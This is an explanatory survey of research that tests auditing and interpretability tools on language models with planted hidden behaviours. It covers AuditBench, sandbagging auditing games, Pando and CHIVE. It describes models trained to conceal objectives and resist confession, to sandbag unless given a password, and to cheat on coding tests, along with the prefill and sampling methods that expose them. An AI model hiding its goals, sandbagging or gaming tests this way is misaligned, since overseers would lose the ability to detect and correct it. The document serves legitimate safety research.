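Outside researchers could not study the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of the original reinforcement learning. The new model exploited errors that were left out of this training, and it almost never revealed its objective under automated questioning.

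The copy trained against confession was harder to trick than the original. The original model revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples in which it wrote the user's turn, and in 11.4% of samples in which it completed a third-person description of the assistant. Both techniques essentially failed on the copy, even though its training did not include these attacks. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model in an unfamiliar role will reveal what it was trained to hide.

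The researchers also tried an SAE that, unlike the one in the original game, had never been trained on the planted documents. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that was active when the model quoted country populations in brackets, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which are planted behaviours. It was also active on the planted documents. But in the original Llama it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its label would not have alerted an auditor. The researchers knew what to look for, and they did not run an auditing game to test whether someone who didn't know would have noticed the feature.

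### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one hidden behaviour gives little evidence about which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

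The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents that described PRISM-4 as having the behaviour but did not demonstrate it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers prepared examples of how to resist such questions. They instructed a separate model to play PRISM-4 with the behaviour, used automated questioning to make it admit the behaviour, and had a language model rewrite the admissions as answers that did not reveal it.

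They then used these examples to train the planted models not to confess, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them only on the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) used the rewritten answers as good examples and the confessions as bad ones, and it produced models that confessed less.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each of the 56 models 16 times in each of 13 configurations. In every configuration it could chat with the model, set the model's system prompt and continue a conversation, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour.

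The black-box tools included prefilling, which forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words; sampling the user's turn; and text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. Three more were "scaffolded" versions of these three, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent. Another tool supplied conversations that Petri, an automated tester, had already run. The five white-box tools were an SAE, an activation oracle, the logit lens (which translates activations into likely next words) and two kinds of steering vector.

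| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion did best mainly because it suited one method of planting. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. The overall rate of 58.0% therefore implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model that learned its hidden behaviour from documents tends to reveal it when continuing a document. An auditor has no reason to expect a real fault to come from such documents.

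The white-box results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the five white-box tools and the agent with no extra tool.

| Planting method | Training against confession | Average white-box gain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

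The gains and losses roughly cancel when averaged over all four groups. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss, so the other four tools must have beaten the plain agent by a few points on average. Activation oracles and steering with a vector made from confession-like prefills were the strongest, each beating the plain agent on eight of the 14 behaviours. On models trained on transcripts and with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on the plain agent by more than 2.1 points.

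Results for individual behaviours can look much more impressive. On the document-trained model with SFT, the plain agent found scepticism toward AI regulation in one of 16 runs. An SAE raised this to eight, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15. A paper that compared only the SAE with the plain agent would have reported an eightfold gain and missed that two black-box tools did better.

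The white-box tools had one disadvantage. The SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens returned results for 50 fixed, generic prompts, whereas the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to explore. One behaviour appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, so those 50 prompts may not produce the relevant activations. No white-box tool helped to find this behaviour, but the agent found it with scaffolded user sampling in 15 of 16 runs on one SFT model and 14 of 16 on the other. The benchmark therefore compares particular versions of the tools, and an activation oracle might do better if the agent could choose the prompts.

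*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found black-box methods hard to beat. It trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Models in one family gave replies that fit a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Black-box techniques based on prefilling did best in all three settings at helping an AI auditor guess the secret.

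### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts, then had a language model either judge whether the output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour or guess the behaviour from the output alone. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the investigator agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

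Agents underuse good tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often began the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why scaffolding, in which a helper model wrote many unusual prompts, made such a difference.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent from a search that would have succeeded. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the plain agent, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering did more damage because the steered models often gave false confessions, which the agents then investigated.

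Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One planted model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded by asking the model ordinary coding questions and never checked for this kind of cheating. The agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents took this for flattery.

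The last cause is the most important for judging interpretability research. A paper may show that a tool's output contains the right answer, but the person choosing the example already knows the answer, while an auditor has to pick it out of many other outputs that look equally plausible. A more capable agent might close part of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A benchmark score with Haiku 4.5 therefore applies to that agent with that tool, and researchers should measure it again when they change either one.

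### How much the numbers can support

Each success rate comes from 56 × 16 = 896 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* runs would be

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The binomial standard error for the plain agent is √(0.355 × 0.645 / 896), or about 1.6 percentage points, so a five-point difference between two tools would look convincing.

But the runs are not independent, because there are 64 for each behaviour and some behaviours are far easier to find than others. The plain agent identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the one that defers to mistaken users in only 17. In the extreme case, where an agent finds each behaviour either every time or never, 64 runs provide no more information than one, so *n* falls to 14 and the standard error becomes √(0.355 × 0.645 / 14), or about 13 points.

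The true figure lies somewhere between these two. A common approximation replaces *n* with an effective number of runs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per behaviour, and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With *m* = 64 and a moderate *ρ* of 0.3, the 896 runs give about as much information as 45 independent runs, and the standard error is about seven points. Testing more behaviours would reduce this error, but running each model 160 times instead of 16 would barely change it.

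The smaller error estimate is suitable for a claim about these 56 models. But an auditor usually wants to know how a tool would do on a behaviour outside the benchmark, and the number of behaviours tested matters most for that.

Comparing tools on the same behaviours recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose the plain agent always finds five of the 14 behaviours and never finds the others, and a new tool finds the same five plus three more. The rates are 36% and 57%, close to the real figures for the plain agent and scaffolded text completion. If a researcher treats them as separate samples, the difference of 21 points has a standard error of about 18 points and could easily be chance. A paired comparison takes the difference on each behaviour, which is 0 for eleven and 1 for three. The standard error of the average difference is about 11 points, because behaviours that are easy or hard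 for both tools no longer add noise.

Even so, three changes are weak evidence that the tool helps. If it had no effect, each change would be as likely to favour the plain agent as the tool, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Getting this probability below 5% takes at least six changes in the same direction, with none in the other. With 14 behaviours, an all-or-nothing comparison can therefore show that a tool helps only if it helps on nearly half of them. Partial gains on many behaviours are easier to detect. If a tool raised the success rate on each behaviour by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of ten, the paired standard error would be only 2.7 points.

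Pairing also helps because an average can hide opposite effects. With Petri's conversations, the agent found the deferential model's hidden behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the plain agent, but found the animal-welfare model's in 37, compared with 60. Petri's overall success rate is 4.6 percentage points below the plain agent's, but an auditor with time for both methods might still benefit from running them separately and combining the reports.

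The researchers compared 12 tools with the plain agent, and the best of 12 will tend to look better than it is. They also tuned the tools on 12 models that covered six of the 14 behaviours, and the overall success rates combine these six with the eight behaviours not used in tuning. The success rate on those eight alone would be a fairer estimate of how well a tool would work on a new behaviour.

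### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The main objection to all these tests is that planting a behaviour may leave marks that a naturally acquired one would not. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on data almost entirely about that behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the resulting marks can be easy to see.

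They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the planted behaviour, through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts. They translated these averages into words and used them as steering vectors. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, the words included "Culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes in answer to unrelated prompts.

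An AI agent given these results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with planted behaviours, asking the models at most five questions. It identified the subject for 82% of the models when it could ask no questions. The best agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, with 50 questions.

The researchers suspected overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if they had overfitted. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left few traces or none.

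An audit tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting traces of the narrow training rather than the hidden behaviour. This may partly explain why white-box tools helped most on AuditBench's document-trained models, since half of the transcript-trained models' data was ordinary conversations.

Minder and colleagues proposed mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten about the planted facts substantially reduced the traces, and with equal amounts of each, their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, some models, especially a small Llama, learned the planted facts less well with the mixed data.

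Later work casts doubt on this remedy. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models to show one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods on two small base models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This matters because any method can catch a quirk more easily when the model shows it more often.

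The models still differed greatly in how readable they were, and no ranking of training methods held across all quirks, tools and base models. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. These results may disagree with those of Minder and colleagues because the quirks, tools and training recipes were different, but researchers can't assume that mixing in unrelated data makes a model a harder test.

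Two ways of planting the quirk tended to hide it better. One was to work it into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. This usually produced some of the least readable models, but it requires the developer's training data and a lot of computation. The other, distillation, takes less computation and trains a fresh model on the outputs of a model that has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for distilled models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly, possibly because the new model sees only ordinary-sounding answers and not the odd documents that taught the quirk.

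Szablewski and colleagues also found that tools generally did better when they could compare the modified model with the original. Auditors of frontier models usually have no such reference, so scores that depend on one overstate how well a tool would work for them. The experiments used models of about one billion parameters with harmless quirks, and the results may not hold for larger models with more dangerous behaviours.

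Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked whether planted models still worked as language models. In Pando, a suite of models with hidden decision rules, the released models' written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's, and their chat quality had dropped. In another suite, two models each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

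Across 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens recovered the quirk better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). The researchers recommend checking knowledge, chat quality, and the naturalness of both the reasoning and the activations before using a planted model to judge tools. They prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning and advise against mixing in chat data by default. They also propose blending the fine-tuned weights back toward the original ones:

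W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted

At *q* = 1 the model has the full planted behaviour, and at *q* = 0 it is the original. The researcher can lower *q* to undo damage, but has to check that enough of the behaviour remains.

Ordinary mistakes can do similar harm. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the transcripts of their first audits and found that a fifth contained replies in which the model also wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models. This happened because 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. Without the scan, an agent could have flagged the fault as a hidden behaviour or wasted time on it.

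### Audits that include innocent models

All 56 models in AuditBench contain a planted behaviour, and the agent is told that the model it is auditing has one. Sheshadri and colleagues report no run on a model without one. The agent is also encouraged to submit close to the full ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Like the hidden-objective game, the benchmark therefore does not measure false alarms.

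This also affects the comparison between tools. A tool that prompts the agent to name many common faults, such as flattery, could score some hits by luck. Researchers could measure this by auditing the original Llama in the same way and checking how often the ten guesses match one of the 14 behaviours. They would also have to allow for faults the original model really has, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

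In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute ran a game to study sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but they had distracting habits such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win outright, it had to identify both sandbagging models and clear the other three.

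The auditors first used transcripts, prompting and probes for deception. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly identified all three normal models as sandbaggers. Calling every model a sandbagger would have given two correct answers. The distracting habits had made the normal models look suspicious, and one sandbagger's transcripts and answers to unusual prompts did not reveal that it was sandbagging. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also responded to the distracting habits, and the auditors found it hard to tell when to trust them.

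In a later phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for proving it. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. They did not know their earlier results when this phase began.

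The innocent models in this game were built to mislead, so false alarms were probably more frequent than they would be with ordinary models. The sandbaggers had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, and a model that reasoned about hiding its abilities might be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

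An audit needs many clean models to estimate a tool's false-alarm rate well. If a tool raises no false alarms on three clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 63% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. With no false alarms on 30 clean models, the limit falls to about 10%. The clean models should differ from one another, for the same reason that 64 runs on one behaviour do not count as 64 separate tests. An agent should be free to report that it found nothing, and should not know how many of the models have a planted behaviour.

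## Separating what a tool reveals from what prompting reveals

Suppose a researcher trains a model to recommend only used cars, and asks two investigators to find the rule. One has an SAE, notices an active feature about the condition of goods, and asks the model whether condition matters. The model answers that it only recommends used cars, and the researcher credits the SAE. But the other investigator, who has no SAE, could have learned the rule by asking the model how it decides. When a model discloses its rule this readily, any tool that leads an investigator to ask about cars will look useful.

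In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use the term "elicitation confounder" for a gain credited to a white-box tool that prompting alone would have produced. Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box tools consistently helped an auditor more than the model's ordinary answers did, but less than black-box techniques such as prefilling. If they had compared the tools only with ordinary answers, they would have reported a clear success for interpretability. On AuditBench, too, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator did best with black-box tools.

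### Models that explain themselves, and models that don't

Pando is a benchmark that controls how much a model will reveal when asked. Each model makes one of three yes/no decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. An input has ten named fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five with numbers (such as price or horsepower). The hidden rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4, where depth is the number of fields tested before reaching an answer. A depth-2 rule might say yes to used cars under $40,000 and to new cars under $20,000.

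The researchers planted these rules in copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, under three conditions.

- In the faithful condition, the model learned to follow each answer with a short, correct reason.
- In the no-explanation condition, it learned only the answers.
- In the misleading condition, it learned to give reasons from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one.

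There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, condition and depth. The researchers accepted each model only after it gave the right answer at least 95% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues test each model on 100 inputs, split evenly between yes and no. An AI agent sees ten of them with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten. GPT-5.1 writes the rule it infers, GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The inputs are fixed, so a tool cannot gain an advantage from a larger budget of questions. One of the tools is black-box and prefills the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because", then records how the model continues.

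### The most a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let *D* be the ten labelled examples, *V* the model's explanation of itself, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Let A(·) be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

*I* is the information the tool's output adds about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The tool can raise an ideal predictor's accuracy by at most the square root of half of *I*, so it cannot raise that accuracy if it adds no information.

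The bound holds because an ideal predictor always picks the likelier answer, so a tool can raise its accuracy by at most the average amount it shifts the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits that average shift to the square root in the formula.

Working backwards, a gain of 5 percentage points requires

I ≥ 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats

A nat is a unit of information, and an evenly balanced yes/no answer contains about 0.69 nats. The bound allows a tool to add 5 points by supplying 0.005 nats, which is under 1% of the answer's information. A gain of 10 points needs four times as much, or 0.02 nats. But information does not guarantee a gain. If "yes" is 90% likely and a tool moves that to 85% on some inputs and 95% on others, the best guess is still "yes" every time.

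The bound also applies only to ideal predictors, which GPT-5.1 is not. A real agent may improve because a tool helps it use the ten examples better, even if the tool adds no information beyond them.

### What the tools added

The table gives the average accuracy on held-out inputs, in percent, for each condition.

| What the agent received besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
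|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself faithfully, asking it "why?" worked best, but when its explanations were misleading, asking did worse than not asking. Relevance patching had its largest lead over the bare examples, 6.4 points, when the explanations were faithful. A study that didn't also test asking the model would therefore have reported the tool's best result where the tool wasn't needed.

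When explanations were absent or misleading, only the gradient methods helped, raising scores by roughly 3 to 5 points. These methods measure how strongly each field of the input pushes the model toward yes or no. Relevance patching changes how the gradient calculation passes through certain parts of the network. *RelP* (2025) reports that this estimates the effects of activation patching more closely than ordinary gradients do. Averaged across all three conditions, the other white-box tools in the table scored between 2.3 points below and 0.5 points above the bare examples. Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so these differences mean little.

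Relevance patching has a larger advantage when the agent is scored on naming the fields in the rule. This score, F1, combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the agent named. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4% and the bare examples 61.6%. Much of that advantage disappears from the accuracy score because an agent that knows the fields still has to work out the thresholds. At depth 4, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time. Relevance patching's lead in accuracy was largest when examples were scarce, at about 10 points with three.

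The method in the last row of the table makes the gains harder to interpret. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It has no access to the model's internals, yet it matched plain gradients and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching in the misleading condition. It has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, but its score still shows that GPT-5.1 left information in the examples unused. Some of the gradient methods' gain may come from making up for that unused information. Relevance patching probably adds something more, because it also beat the voting method at naming fields, by 78.4% to 68.0% without explanations.

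The bound concerns a person who has already asked the model and then adds a tool. Pando's main test doesn't measure this, because the agent gets either the explanation or a white-box tool, never both. The faithful condition therefore shows that asking beats each tool, but not whether a tool would add anything after asking.

Before testing a white-box tool on a different set of models, researchers can check whether the models' ordinary outputs already reveal their planted quirks. Szablewski and colleagues gave a language model samples of these outputs and asked it to guess each model's quirk. It mostly failed, as they wanted, but it did moderately well on models that had learned about submarines from synthetic documents, so the researchers left those models out of their main results.

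### Reading the task or reading the decision

Zhong and colleagues think most of the tools failed because their outputs describe the task rather than how the model makes its decision. A model judging a car represents the car's brand, price and condition whether or not its rule uses them. In one example, the rule was to say yes to used cars. The SAE features for a BMW included features for car brands, car safety and the condition of items, and the agent could not tell which mattered.

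To test this account, the researchers converted each tool's output on 80 of the car models into an importance score for each of the five two-valued fields. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the rule used it.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
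| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features distinctive of the input | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives some fields high scores in nearly every model, mostly because of what Gemma learned before anyone planted a rule. Scores from relevance patching depend mainly on the planted rule. For each of the ten fields, both gradient methods separated models that used the field from models that didn't with an AUROC of at least 0.79, whereas the SAE scores were at chance.

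*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggests that tools that describe activations in words may also just repeat the input. On tests of extracting facts from an activation, a language model that saw only the input text did as well as these tools or better.

The analysis is less conclusive for SAEs than for the logit lens. An SAE feature counted toward a field only if its written label mentioned that field, and the labels of the gradient-ranked features almost never did. Their near-zero scores may therefore reflect poor labels as much as missing information. One variant also showed a faint signal, with the labels of active features mentioning colour more strongly when the rule used colour.

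### How far the result reaches

The ranking of the tools was much the same in all three scenarios, with three input formats, with three to 50 examples, and when the researchers mixed general text into the training data.

The fixed procedure for inferring the rule could still have hidden a good tool's value. To check, Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours improving the procedure. The agent could combine tools, and it tried 78 versions. The best version scored 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones with SAE features and probes. This is mild evidence that better prompts alone would not make the failed tools useful, though one search by one team cannot rule out that they would.

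In a personal recap, *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the team describes several times when a prompt seemed to make a tool work, but the researcher had looked only at the encouraging part of the output or the gain was not statistically significant. The team member also acknowledges that the no-explanation models sometimes gave useful reasons, so prompting could still reveal something in that condition.

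Wang and colleagues re-examined the benchmark and found that the inference step is noisy. They ran the same relevance-patching agent five times on one depth-3 model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% because it inferred a different rule nearly every time. Averaging over 240 models per condition removes much of this noise, but a result on a handful of models would be too noisy to trust. They also found that many rules are simpler than their depth suggests. Because the answers at the ends of the branches were chosen at random, a test of a field sometimes leads to the same answer either way. On the 100 test inputs, a single field was enough to reproduce ten of the 20 depth-2 rules they checked.

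Their most serious finding is that one released model, which had learned only to say yes or no, gave no reason when asked for one, and an audit of it went worse than an audit of a retrained model with the same rule. The models in Pando's no-explanation condition may therefore give no reasons partly because their ability to talk was damaged. A deployed model that conceals its reasons would probably talk fluently. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most knowledge and chat quality. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens can do better than its results on the released models indicate.

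### Does failure on an easy task predict failure on a hard one?

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results carry over to real audits. Pando is a favourable setting, with a small model, short rules and labelled inputs, and they think a tool that fails there is unlikely to succeed in a harder setting.

This argument works when the hard task contains the easy one. A tool that cannot show which of ten labelled fields decides a yes/no answer will probably not show which detail in a long conversation made a model refuse. The argument is much weaker for audits in which the investigator doesn't know which concepts the model is using. Pando's agents already know that the task is about cars and what the fields are, so a tool that only describes the task gives them no new information. In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, by contrast, SAE features provided the useful discovery that the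 model was representing reward-model errors while it wrote a recipe.

The setting also favours some tools over others. The SAEs and circuit-tracing components came from the original Gemma and were not trained further on the planted models. The recap attributes this to cost, fairness and a worry that training SAEs on relevant data would leak extra examples. It adds that SAEs may be similarly undertrained in real situations. Gradients suit the benchmark unusually well because each field corresponds to a few specific words in the input, which may not be true of a hidden motive.

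The recap therefore treats Pando's negative results as more reliable than its positive ones, and recommends the benchmark mainly as a sanity check. That seems right for tools that claim to show which inputs drive a decision. The gradient methods' gains are weaker evidence about real audits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about all such tests, because it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Zhong and colleagues propose extending Pando to rules that depend on something the input never states explicitly. If the tools that failed on named fields also failed there, that would directly support the claim about harder settings.

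## Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Real faults arise without anyone planting them, so researchers have no known answer to compare with an explanation. They can still test the explanation by checking its predictions. If the explanation is that a phrase in the prompt causes the fault, deleting that phrase should make the fault disappear. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs, such as the prompt without that phrase.

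### From human predictors to language models

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this kind of test with 32 students. The students predicted the outputs of two small classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version of the test, they predicted the classifier's output for new inputs. In the counterfactual version, they saw an input with the classifier's output and predicted its output for an altered copy. They made every prediction twice, first without explanations and then with them. The classifier got half of the items wrong, so a student who just gave the correct label for each item would do no better than chance.

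Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. A method that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance, so even these gains are uncertain. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

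*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the before-and-after design as a pair of predictions. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer, *x′* the changed input and *e* the explanation. A predictor *P* guesses the model's answer to *x′* without *e* and then with it:

uplift = accuracy of P(x, y, e, x′) − accuracy of P(x, y, x′)

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such follow-up questions on which the model answers as its explanation implies. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork, but it answered that pork belly is not hard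 to find there. Precision was about 80% on yes/no questions, and more plausible explanations were no more precise. The study did not measure how many of the answers a reader could have guessed without an explanation.

That omission matters more when the predictor is a language model, which is cheaper than a person but has a lot of knowledge of its own. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes. The models still predicted a classifier's outputs with over 70% accuracy on several datasets. Half of the items were the classifier's errors, so the models must have made many of the same errors. Hiding the class names did not solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" was then one that only revealed the hidden names. Poché and colleagues recommend including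 more of the classifier's errors, testing an explanation that only reveals the class names, and using several predictor models.

### How CHIVE finds behaviours and their causes

Most tests of this kind on language models plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and check whether it influenced the model, so researchers know in advance what kind of cause to look for. *Would this change your answer?*, which Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks published in August 2026, introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a four-step pipeline for collecting more varied cases.

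1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours. It also writes a yes/no question that another model will use to detect the behaviour in any response.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changed. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments per behaviour.
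4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

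In the other experiments, the names "upper" and "lower" led to errors in about 57% of responses, so other names that suggest limits also misled the model. The error rate was 93% when the agent showed Gemma the function without the rest of the script, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. A comment explaining what the parameters do lowered the rate only to 73%.

The researchers use only the measured results, because the agent's written explanation may be partly wrong or leave out a cause. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between.

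The gap between these thresholds protects the labels from sampling noise. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it, the measured change has a standard error of at most √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 points. An edit with no effect could easily appear to move the rate by 15 points, but almost never by 50. The false claims are also plausible, because each one tests an idea that the investigating agent took seriously.

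Filters then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. An evaluation run cost about $3,300 in calls to Opus, or roughly $1.90 per investigation, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

### Three tools, no uplift

The researchers used these claims to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and all but Karvonen had worked on NLAs, so they had reason to hope for a good result.

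The predictor was an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The baseline agent had only the transcript and the claim, while the other agents could each make up to five calls to one tool. With the activation oracle, the agent chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about its activations. With the NLA or the SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returned a description of each token's activation, and the SAE returned a list of the activation's 15 most active features.

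The tools were read-only because an agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Steering or patching the activations would come close to doing the same.

The table gives the agents' AUROC on the Gemma claims.

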